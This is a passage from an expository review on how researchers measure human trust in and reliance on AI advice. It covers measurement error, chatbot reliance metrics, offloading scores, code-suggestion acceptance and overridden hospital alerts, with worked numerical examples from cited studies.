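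One reason for the inconsistency may be that tasks that are hard for people are often hard for the aid too. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of difficulty. People who find a task hard may rely on the aid more, even when they would do better alone, but they may also notice that it makes more mistakes and trust it less. An experiment can separate these effects by making people busier without making the aid less accurate. If reliance then rises and trust doesn't, workload is causing the gap.

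People sometimes rely on AI they don't trust because they have no alternative. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students in think-aloud sessions and interviews were sceptical of AI's accuracy, especially in mathematics, but used it anyway. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Social barriers kept them from asking human experts, whom they trusted more. A lack of alternatives explains well why low trust scores can accompany high reliance, but interviews can't show how common this is. A university could test the explanation by giving a randomly chosen half of its students a tutor who answers at night. If it is right, those students should use AI less without trusting it less.

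*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes that trust affects how people respond to a system's errors only if they have a clear choice and run some risk by depending on it. The researchers assigned 88 people to a high-risk or a low-risk group and had them fly a simulated aircraft while dealing with a signalling system. Patton lists the study among several in which a system's reliability affected people's behaviour partly through trust.

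Many online experiments involve little risk. Warren and colleagues paid a flat £4.50, so participants lost nothing by using a wrong verdict. Srinivasan and Thomason, who found a strong link between stated trust and behaviour, paid 10 cents for each correct decision. This fits the proposal, but the two studies also differ in many other ways, including when they asked about trust.

Accountability probably also matters. A nurse who must justify every override may follow a program she doubts, and a lawyer may check the work of a program she trusts because she has to sign the document. To separate this effect from workload, researchers could randomly require some people to explain overrides and others to explain acceptances, which takes equal effort. If accountability matters, the two requirements should shift reliance in opposite directions without changing trust scores. Accountability seems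 to be the least tested of these explanations.

### Influence that people don't notice

People can only report the influences they are aware of. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give plausible reasons for their behaviour without having access to the real ones. Somebody may believe that she judged a claim on the evidence when the AI's verdict at the top of the screen had already shaped how she read it. She would then report modest trust in the AI while relying on it heavily.

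Warren and colleagues asked participants to tick what they had based each decision on. The group without explanations saw text that only repeated the verdict and the certainty, but they still ticked "AI explanation" for 34% of their decisions. They weren't necessarily wrong, since the text included the verdict, but such ticks only loosely indicate what influenced a decision.

Warren and colleagues showed every participant the AI's verdict on every claim, so their study can't compare how much the verdict changes people's decisions with how much people say it does. A better test would randomly hide the verdict on some claims to measure its effect. If people don't notice the influence, the measured effect should be larger than the reported one and should not shrink when they have more time or more at stake.

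### How noisy scores shrink a correlation

Measurement error can make a strong relationship look weak. Reliability, the consistency of a score, runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, then:

- observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the reliance score)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6, the trust scale has a reliability of 0.9 and the reliance score has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40. A reader would conclude that trust accounts for 16% of the variance in reliance, when the true figure is 36%. Researchers can correct the observed correlation by dividing it by the same square root, which gives 0.40 ÷ 0.67 = 0.6.

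A reliability of 0.5 is quite plausible for reliance, because researchers often see only a few relevant decisions from each person. Suppose people's true switch rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of the true rates is 0.2² = 0.04. A rate calculated from *n* disagreements also varies by chance, with an average variance of 0.20 ÷ *n*. The reliability is the true variance as a share of the total, which simplifies to *n* ÷ (*n* + 5):

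| Disagreements per person | Reliability of the switch rate | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, a typical participant disagreed with the AI about eight times. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues made eight decisions each. If their reliance score had a reliability of 0.6 and their trust scale one of 0.9, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation between trust and reliance from 0.425 to 0.58. Trust would then account for a third of the variance in reliance instead of 18%.

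Noise is unlikely to explain all of the low correlations. Correcting Patton's average of 0.15 for reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 raises it to 0.22, and even very poor reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 raise it only to 0.33. Researchers can check for noise in data they already have by splitting each person's cases into two halves and seeing how well one half predicts the other. They can also give people more cases. If noise is the cause, the correlation should rise towards a ceiling as cases are added, whereas effort or self-confidence would keep it low.

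If the researcher underestimates the reliabilities, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1. The corrected correlation describes how strongly people's underlying trust and reliance are related, which is useful for theory, but anyone predicting Ruth's behaviour from her questionnaire answers still has only the observed correlation to go by.

### Narrow ranges and mixed groups

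A correlation also shrinks if people hardly differ in trust. When everybody in an experiment has used the same decent system for 20 minutes, most ratings may lie between 4 and 6. If the correlation is 0.6 among people in general, but the standard deviation of trust is half as large in the sample, the sample will show a correlation of about 0.35. Patton's average covers many studies and doesn't adjust for how much trust varied in each.

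Stated trust and behaviour also diverge when advice has little effect on people's choices, because a trust score then has little to predict. According to *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when money was at stake.

Combining groups that used different systems causes the opposite error, as it did with the trust and distrust scores of Scharowski and colleagues. Suppose one group uses a good program and has an average trust of 5 and an average reliance of 70%, while an equally large group uses a bad one and has averages of 3 and 40%. Within each group, trust and reliance are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 point and 15 percentage points. The correlation across everybody is still 0.5. Researchers should therefore report correlations within each system as well as overall. To test whether a narrow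 range of trust is lowering the correlation, they can check whether it is higher in studies where trust varies more.

Trust and reliance may also be related nonlinearly. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Lee and See, as well as Kahr and colleagues (2024), on this point. For example, people might ignore a program if they rate their trust in it below 3, follow it increasingly often between 3 and 5, and almost always follow it above 5. A sample with ratings only between 5 and 7 would then show hardly any correlation between trust and reliance, even though everyone in it follows the advice because they trust it. A plot of reliance against trust would reveal this pattern if the sample included people with low trust.

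### When people answer, and what counts as reliance

Researchers usually ask about trust at the end of a study, so working with the system can change the rating. Sheridan suggested in 1989 that relying on automation leads people to trust it, because they want to trust the things they depend on. Someone who has accepted the AI's verdict seven times out of eight may rate it highly partly to make sense of those decisions. This would strengthen the correlation between stated trust and reliance even if trust had not influenced any decision.

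Collecting trust ratings at the end of a study can weaken their correlation with behaviour. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot and then rate it in a survey. The ratings mostly tracked how often people followed it, but people who rated one assistant 2.5 out of 7 still followed it on 61% of final questions. In some of the experiments, participants learned the correct answer to the last question before taking the survey. Someone who had just discovered that they had followed a false argument could reasonably give a very low rating, which would match how they would behave next time rather than how they had behaved so far.

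Researchers can test whether people adjust their stated trust to their behaviour by asking about trust before, during and after the task. If they do, their decisions should predict later ratings, whereas if trust guides behaviour, earlier ratings should predict later decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason partly did this by comparing each rating with the next decision. They found a strong link, which suggests that stated trust and behaviour diverge partly because ratings are collected late. But a person's earlier decisions could still have shaped both the rating and the next decision.

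If researchers score reliance by agreement, overlap between people's own answers and the AI's can also distort the correlation between stated trust and reliance. Some people happen to share the AI's view more often than others, which adds noise unrelated to the advice. Suppose the overlap averages 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the switch rate averages 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the two are unrelated, a correlation of 0.6 between trust and the switch rate becomes about 0.47 between trust and the agreement rate.

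Overlap between people's own answers and the AI's can also make trust correlate with agreement. Raees and Papangelis point out that people might trust a system highly just because it aligns with them. They would then often agree with the AI even if its advice never changed their minds. Warren and colleagues did not record participants' answers before they saw the advice, so some of their 0.425 correlation could have arisen this way. Recording those answers and correlating trust with the switch rate as well as the agreement rate would show how much.

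### What each measure can be used for

Trust scores are useful for studying attitudes. They can show whether people in one group distrust a system more than people in another, or whether users trust a new version less than the old one. They may also help predict who will use an optional tool, since trust can affect behaviour more when use is voluntary than when an employer requires it. When reliance is low, measuring both trust and self-confidence can help show whether people doubt the AI or are just confident in their own judgement.

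Trust scores may also help to find people who have stopped checking. In Patton's list, three correlations between trust and how much people watched the automation average −0.31, though they come from only 41 people in two studies. In the study by Warren and colleagues, more trusting people based fewer of their decisions on the evidence documents (a correlation of −0.29). If someone has a high trust score, a manager could reasonably look at how carefully they check the AI's work, but the link is too weak to conclude from the score alone that they check it carelessly.

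Trust scores can't show how often people follow wrong advice, and behaviour is an equally poor measure of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from features of people's interactions with the AI, which a tool could record without asking users anything, but they could not identify moments of high and low trust accurately enough. Designers who want to know what users think of a system therefore still have to ask them.

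Short trust ratings repeated during a task can also help decide when to step in. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI give reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A workplace tool that did this would have to keep interrupting people to ask how much they trust it, and they might soon stop answering carefully.

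## Reliance on chatbots

The measures so far were designed for experiments in which a program gives one verdict per case. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash may read several replies, copy some sentences, ignore others, and never write down what they thought beforehand. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the agreement rate and the switch rate fail in this setting.

Researchers can keep the older design if they control the conversation. In the logic experiment by Bo and colleagues, every participant saw one reply that the researchers had generated in advance, on a question with an answer key. Researchers can use this design to study how people respond to a finished reply, but not whether they would have asked for one or what they would have asked next.

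### Four assumptions that fail

The agreement rate treats advice as a single thing that a person accepts or rejects. A chatbot asked about knee surgery may give arguments for operating and for physiotherapy, warn about infection, and lean towards physiotherapy. A patient who takes the warning seriously but books the operation counts as rejecting the advice, even if the reply changed which hospital she chose. The reply may also be right about infection and wrong about recovery time, so a researcher can't classify the whole reply as correct or incorrect. Scoring each claim separately would help, but someone would have to split the text into claims and decide how much each one matters.

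To calculate the switch rate, researchers must record a person's answer before and after the advice. Suppose a student with no view on rent control asks a chatbot for arguments, then for objections, and then for a verdict. The arguments turn her against rent control, and the verdict is also against it. If the researcher records her first answer just before the verdict, she already agrees with the chatbot, so she doesn't count as switching. If the researcher asks before the conversation starts, the student has no answer to give.

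RAIR, RSR and the simple over-reliance rate can be calculated only when the right answer is known, and no answer key exists for a question like "Should I leave my job?" Even where standards exist, several answers can meet them, as when two programs pass the same tests but one is much easier to maintain.

Finally, all these measures assume that everyone sees the same advice. But chatbot users decide when to ask, and they get different replies because they word their questions differently. One person asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and another asks whether it is safe with blood pressure tablets. If the second follows the reply more often, she may have received better advice.

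### People who choose to ask

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them choose whether to ask a chatbot. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on any puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give and briefly justify either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. Participants consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

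These two rates don't describe all 359 people, because a third of them had no chatbot and the others used it on just over half of the puzzles. On puzzles where the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, participants with access to it read that answer and gave it as their own about 0.528 × 0.798 = 42% of the time.

The 79.8% also doesn't predict what would happen if everyone were shown the wrong answer, because people who consult the chatbot differ from those who don't. Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In a second experiment with 485 people, the 170 who used the chatbot once or never scored lower on trust than the rest (3.45 against 4.44) and would probably have rejected more wrong answers.

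The follow rate among people who ask a chatbot can rise even when the chatbot does less harm. For example, 60 people might ask a chatbot a question and get a wrong answer. Of the 40 who are trusting, 36 follow it, and of the 20 who are cautious, 9 follow it, so the follow rate is 45 ÷ 60 = 75%. If a warning persuades the cautious people not to ask, the follow rate rises to 36 ÷ 40 = 90%, although 9 fewer people follow the wrong answer.

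Shaw and Nave chose at random who could ask a chatbot, so this problem doesn't affect a comparison of everyone who could ask with everyone who couldn't. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The chatbot's wrong answers lowered the group's accuracy by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points. If they did harm only where people consulted it, they lowered accuracy on those puzzles by 14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points, which is the part of the 79.8% that the chatbot caused. The other 53 points come from people who would have been wrong anyway. By the same arithmetic, wrong answers made people get wrong somewhat more than half of the puzzles they would have solved alone, and right answers fixed about 86% of the mistakes they would have made alone. These estimates assume that having a chatbot available doesn't make people think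 less about the puzzles on which they don't use it.

Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across their three experiments with 1,372 people, they classified 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer as surrender. But they classified cases by the final answer, which doesn't show how much scrutiny people gave the chatbot's answer. People were counted as surrendering even if they reached the tempting answer alone and asked the chatbot to confirm it, or studied its reasoning and found it convincing.

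Their third experiment tested whether people would resist wrong answers more if they had a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. Among those who consulted a wrong chatbot, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. However, the bonus and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles on their own:

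| Third experiment | Solved without chatbot | Solved, chatbot right | Solved, chatbot wrong | Mistakes corrected by chatbot | Right answers lost to chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 45% | 28% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% | 29% |

The last two columns compare each group with its own results without a chatbot. For example, the group without a bonus lost (42.4 − 30.7) ÷ 42.4 = 28% of its right answers. By this measure, people with the bonus used the chatbot no better than people without the bonus. They rejected more wrong answers, perhaps largely because they knew the right answer more often. The shares are uncertain by five to seven points either way, so the bonus may still have affected how people judged the chatbot.

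### Declining to answer

Most experiments on advice don't let people say they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people who could always say they didn't know. They were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention and a model that answered nearly all of the questions wrongly.

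Participants typed their answers, and the researchers counted blanks, random typing and replies such as "I'm not sure" as declining to answer. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Declined for money, no AI | Declined for money, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
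| 1b, AI on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, AI on request, confidence rated | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3, AI on request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In every experiment, people with access to AI almost stopped declining. They did so even when a wrong answer cost them money.

In the third experiment, people without AI and without money at stake declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. People with AI declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. Wrong answers rose by 47 points, 30 of them because people stopped declining. A forced-choice experiment would miss most of this increase. If the researchers had made everyone guess first, most of the people who would have declined would have guessed wrong. They would then have switched to the AI's wrong answer, a case that RSR leaves out.

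Accuracy doesn't measure the benefit of declining to answer. Under the payment rule in the third experiment, people without AI would lose about 3 cents on average over the six questions (27% right, 32% wrong), and people with AI about 36 cents (16% right, 76% wrong). Their confidence would not have helped them notice this, since people with no money at stake in the second experiment rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

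Asking participants how confident they were may have made them less likely to decline to answer. In the second experiment they declined only 17% of the time, far less than before, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that rating an answer encouraged people to give one. When they dropped the ratings in the third experiment, the figure rose to 32%. That experiment also used new participants and reminded some of them of the payments before each question, so the ratings may not fully explain the rise.

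The fourth experiment is also relevant to the problem that people choose whether to ask the AI. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined about as rarely as when they had to request it. That is unsurprising here, because people who had to request the answer did so on an average of 5.27 of the 6 questions when no money was at stake. People asked only about half of the time on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which they could try to work out themselves.

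### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Planting wrong answers gives researchers enough mistakes to study. If the advice is usually right, somebody who stops saying "I don't know" may just be using it sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice in their study also rules out this explanation.

The advice was wrong, so following it could not have helped participants, but they didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about facts has good reason to expect a right answer about a film. Fok and Weld judge the choice to rely on AI by what the person could have known, and by that standard many of these answers may have been reasonable. Still, people in the experiments rarely recognised the errors, and the AI led some of them to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have been right. Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions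 correctly, while people without it answered 27.5% correctly.

As with the hand-picked hotel reviews, the results can't show how much harm the advice would do in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Under the 10-cent rule, someone who always copied a model that was right more than about 48% of the time would do better than the average participant without AI. No one has tested whether people also stop declining when the AI is usually right.

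A rough estimate from the puzzle results is that, with a chatbot that is wrong in a share *e* of cases, people would solve 71.0 − 39.5 × *e* percent of the puzzles. At *e* = 5% that is 69%, compared with the 45.8% they solved alone, and access would help until the chatbot was wrong in about 64% of cases. The estimate assumes that people check equally often at any error rate, but they may stop checking if they rarely see a mistake. People might also catch an error more easily if it looks odd, whereas Shaw and Nave had their chatbot give the wrong answer that people are most tempted to give themselves.

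### Text kept or edited

When a chatbot writes a draft, a researcher can compare the draft with what the person finally submits. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest doing this with a normalised edit distance, which can be calculated as:

- edit distance = fewest words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other ÷ number of words in the longer text

A distance of 0 means that the texts are identical. An engineer might ask a chatbot to draft a report that includes the sentence "The bridge is safe for heavy lorries". If she changes it to "The bridge is not safe for heavy lorries", the distance is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125, which looks like heavy reliance, although she rejected the claim. If she instead writes "Heavy lorries can cross the bridge safely", the word at every position changes and the distance is 1, the highest possible, although she accepted the claim.

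Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also propose scoring how similar the texts are in meaning, by sentence and by paragraph. This would count the rewritten sentence as reliance. It may handle the added "not" less well, since both sentences are still about the same bridge and lorries.

Neither comparison shows how carefully the engineer read the draft. She would get the same score whether she kept a paragraph after checking every figure or kept it unread. Some of the wording is also standard in any bridge report, so she might have written it without the chatbot. A control group that writes the report without a chatbot would show how much text overlaps anyway, as it does for the agreement rate.

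### Influence turn by turn

In a long conversation, the final text may contain little of what the chatbot wrote and still be heavily influenced by it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking reliance across turns, including whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. They don't give a formula, but weight of advice is an obvious candidate when the person is estimating a number.

Suppose a programmer expects a new app to take 100 hours. The chatbot estimates 160, and she moves to 130. She mentions that she can reuse some old code, the chatbot lowers its estimate to 150, and she moves to 140. The chatbot then agrees with 140. Her weight of advice is 0.5 on each of the first two turns and undefined on the last. Over the whole conversation, it is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 using the chatbot's first estimate and 40 ÷ 40 = 1 using its last. A study therefore has to state which estimate it uses. Turn-by-turn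 scores at least show when she moved.

Most writing and coding involves no such number, and asking people for their opinion after every reply would interrupt them. Researchers could instead vary an early reply at random. For example, in a class writing about a new bypass, half the students might receive an outline that starts with traffic and half one that starts with noise. If 60% of the first group's essays and 20% of the second group's start with traffic, the outline changed the opening of 40% of the essays, even if the students wrote every sentence themselves. This method measures the average effect on the class but can't show which students the outline influenced.

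### Checking sources

Researchers can also record whether people check what a chatbot tells them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources, because someone who relies heavily on a chatbot and seldom checks it may be over-relying even if the answers happen to be right. They mention lawyers who submitted a brief citing six court cases that a language model had invented, an error that trying to look up any of the cases would have exposed.

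A count of checks is harder to interpret when only some of the material is wrong. Suppose a chatbot drafts a history essay with ten references, two of them invented. A student who looks up two references at random has a 38% chance of finding at least one of the fakes (1 − 8/10 × 7/9). A historian who recognises the eight real references and looks up the other two finds both fakes. Each looked up 20% of the references, but the log doesn't record that the historian checked the other eight from memory. The same problem arises in coding, where a programmer may spot a bug by reading the code without running a test.

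Researchers sometimes record that someone rejected an AI's answer but not how they decided to reject it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants who overrode the AI had looked the answer up elsewhere, so they can't tell whether financial incentives led people to trust their memory or search the internet.

Planting errors in a draft tests more directly whether people check it. If a 20-claim draft contains 4 errors, one editor may remove 3 errors and 1 correct claim, while another removes 3 errors and 10 correct claims. The second caught as many errors but was mostly cutting text. Researchers need to count both the errors and the correct claims removed, which requires knowing which claims are true. For advice about careers or relationships, nobody can know that.

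### Outcomes instead of outputs

When there is no right answer to compare a chatbot's reply with, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at what happened to the user. They define over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. Reliance is appropriate if the user does achieve that outcome, and under-reliance occurs when the user fails without the model and only relying on it would have brought success. They add that the outcome may take days or weeks to appear, for instance after advice on a plan.

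The definition of over-reliance works poorly for job applications. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of an interview with her own letter and 10% with a chatbot's help. If 100 such applicants use the chatbot, about 90 get no interview and count as over-reliant, although using it doubled their chances. The definition of under-reliance depends on what would have happened otherwise. Adding the same condition to over-reliance would fix the problem, so that it means failing with the model when the person would have succeeded without it.

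Nobody can observe the same application both with and without a chatbot's help. Researchers can randomly give some applicants access to a chatbot and compare how many in each group get interviews, which measures the average benefit of access. But the chatbot could have harmed some applicants even if it helped on average.

Whether reliance counts as appropriate also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. A programmer who submits working code she doesn't understand has succeeded if the goal was to finish the task, but may have failed if she has to maintain the code next year.

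### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands over. Software records the screen, mouse and keyboard, and language models turn the recording into a list of steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then estimates the steps an average user would have needed without it. If the person took *n* steps and would have needed *m* without AI:

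- offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a programmer builds a web page in 20 steps, 16 alone and 4 with AI, and each of the 4 would have taken an average user 5 steps without AI. Then *m* is 16 + (4 × 5) = 36 and the score is 16 ÷ 36 = 0.44. The calculation doesn't require an initial answer or a correct answer.

To test the offloading score, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 experienced freelance developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher for the one-hour group. The score was 0.451 for the one-hour group and 0.308 for the four-hour group (*p* = 0.018). The share of code from AI was also higher, 15.2% against 5.2%, but that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.072). Ratings of mental workload were almost the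 same for the two groups.

This doesn't show that the score is better than simpler measures, because *p*-values of 0.018 and 0.072 are not far apart in a study of 40 people. The share of steps that involved AI also differed between the groups, at 16.4% and 9.7% (*p* = 0.03), and calculating it doesn't require estimating what people would have done otherwise. Both groups averaged nearly the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 and 18, but the one-hour group took fewer steps alone.

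A person's score rises if they do less work themselves, even if they delegate no more to AI. If the programmer in the example runs out of time and skips her last 8 steps, *n* falls to 12 and *m* to 28, so her score rises from 0.44 to 0.57. The score can also overstate the work that AI saves, and even be positive when AI adds work. If the AI's code contains bugs that take her 6 extra steps to fix, those steps count in both *n* and *m*, and her score is 16 ÷ 42 = 0.38. She would have needed 36 steps without AI, so she saved only 10 of 36, or 0.28.

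Comparing people with an average user also gives inaccurate scores for those who are not average. If the programmer is an expert who would have needed 2 steps for each of the AI's contributions instead of 5, her true score is 4 ÷ 24 = 0.17. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that individual estimates would be noisy because they have little data on any one person.

The main difficulty in scoring a writing task is that all steps count equally. Suppose one writer asks a chatbot what her essay should argue, which would have taken her 3 steps alone, and then writes it in 20 steps. Her score is 2 ÷ 23 = 0.09. Another works out the argument and writes the essay herself in 20 steps, then has the chatbot format her references, which would have taken her 10 steps. Her score is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30, more than three times as high, although she did the thinking herself. *Metacognitive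 Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that the effects of offloading depend on which tasks people hand over, and that workers may not notice they are doing it, so asking them wouldn't be enough to find out which tasks they offload.

Padmakumar and colleagues partly address this by labelling each AI-assisted step with the kind of help, such as planning or carrying out a plan, and with what the person did with the result. The one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group. For the two essay writers, the labels for the kind of help would show who handed over the planning.

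A high offloading score doesn't show that somebody relied too much. Padmakumar and colleagues asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked. The correlation between the offloading score and how well they answered was only −0.145, which with 40 people is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.17. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out about eleven people who had fairly high offloading scores and understood their code well. Dropping people who don't fit a trend strengthens it, so the second figure is weak evidence about developers in general.

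Five people in the omitted group had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described going back and forth with the model while planning because they didn't want to stick to "one line of thinking". The group handed over a lot of work and still understood the result, so a company that limited offloading scores might stop some of its developers from learning.

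## Measuring deference in real work

Deference means replacing one's own judgement with a system's recommendation. To detect it, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without the system, which workplaces seldom record. A hospital or a court usually keeps only the recommendation and the final decision. If Ruth had worked through her 100 cases in an ordinary job instead of a two-stage experiment, the log would contain 91 accepted recommendations and 9 overrides, but not her first answers.

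That log would look the same for Ruth, who changed her mind 21 times, and for a colleague, Nina, who gives the same final answers but had settled on each one before she saw any advice.

| | Ruth | Nina |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the recommendation | 70 | 91 |
| First answer differed, then changed to the recommendation | 21 | 0 |
| First answer differed and stayed the same | 9 | 9 |
| Log: accepted | 91 | 91 |
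| Log: overridden | 9 | 9 |

Knowing the correct answers wouldn't help the employer tell Ruth from Nina, because in both histories 75 of the 91 accepted recommendations and 4 of the 9 overrides are right. But if the program broke down, Ruth's accuracy would fall from 79% to 70%, while Nina's would stay at 79%. Ruth also gave up six right answers to follow the program, and Nina gave up none. On yes/no questions, the log is consistent with a worker changing her mind any number of times from 0 to 91.

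### Accepted code suggestions

Programming tools keep detailed logs of which suggestions developers accept. As a developer types, the tool shows a suggested continuation in grey, and pressing Tab inserts it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines the accept rate as accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown. Developers at the company ZoomInfo accepted about a third of GitHub Copilot's suggestions, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025).

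The number of suggestions a developer accepts doesn't by itself show how much she defers to the AI, because she may press Tab to save typing what she already had in mind or to insert ten lines she doesn't understand. She may also change the code afterwards. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), participants accepted an average of 18.4 suggestions (standard deviation 30.9) and ignored 36.3. The large standard deviation means that a few people accepted a great many suggestions and pulled the average up. Participants modified accepted code 17.7 times on average and deleted it 0.6 times, so they often edited suggestions after accepting them.

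Rejections are just as ambiguous. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* counts a suggestion as cancelled if the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, but not if she keeps typing. A developer who keeps typing may be writing something else or typing out the suggestion herself.

The accept rate also depends on how often the tool makes suggestions. For example, a developer might see 1,000 suggestions and accept 300. An update then hides 500 suggestions of a kind she rarely takes, of which she would have accepted 50. She now accepts 250 of 500, so her rate rises from 30% to 50% even though she takes less code from the tool. Such filters are realistic, since *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a company whose tool already predicts which suggestions developers will accept. Measuring the share of all written characters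 that came from the tool avoids this problem, but it still counts accepted characters that she would have typed herself.

Researchers can follow a suggestion further by checking whether it ends up in the finished software. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) did this for code review, in which a reviewer comments on proposed changes before they go into a project. They collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025, and counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change followed it and survived into the merged code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

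The study doesn't show that developers rely too little on AI reviewers, because it doesn't establish how many suggestions deserved adoption. If only a sixth of the agents' suggestions were worth adopting, the 16.6% adoption rate would be about right. Agents also made more suggestions than people did, and 85% to 87% of the reviews agents started ended after their first comment, which could mean that developers considered the comment and disagreed or that they never read it. Ignoring a colleague may also have worse consequences than ignoring a program, particularly if the colleague has to approve the change.

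### Overridden medical alerts

Hospital software interrupts doctors with alerts, for instance when they prescribe a drug to which the patient may be allergic. Doctors override most alerts in some systems and a minority in others:

| Alert | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies, one US hospital, 2023 | 101,492 | 98.9% |
| High blood pressure with kidney disease, 15 US clinics, 2021–22 | 1,243 | 59.6% |
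| Painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drug's breakdown, 2020–24 | 2,361 | 37.4% |

The allergy figures come from Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Most of the alerts were poor advice, so the 98.9% override rate is not the extreme under-reliance it appears to be. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely.

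The same log is also consistent with doctors overriding alerts by habit. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% for the others. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. These differences would probably be larger if doctors were weighing each alert. The software asks for a reason, and the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. But doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

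Patient history made a much bigger difference to the painkiller alerts in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Doctors overrode 60% of the 1,412 alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before. The published counts imply that they overrode 37 of the other 949 alerts, or 4%. Override rates ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. Rheumatologists probably see more patients who have taken these drugs for years, so their higher rate doesn't show that they pay less attention to advice.

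Some alerts fire by mistake. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears when a doctor from an outpatient clinic opens a hospital patient's record, and another when doctors start checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished. Overriding these alerts is the only sensible response, but the log records it as rejected advice.

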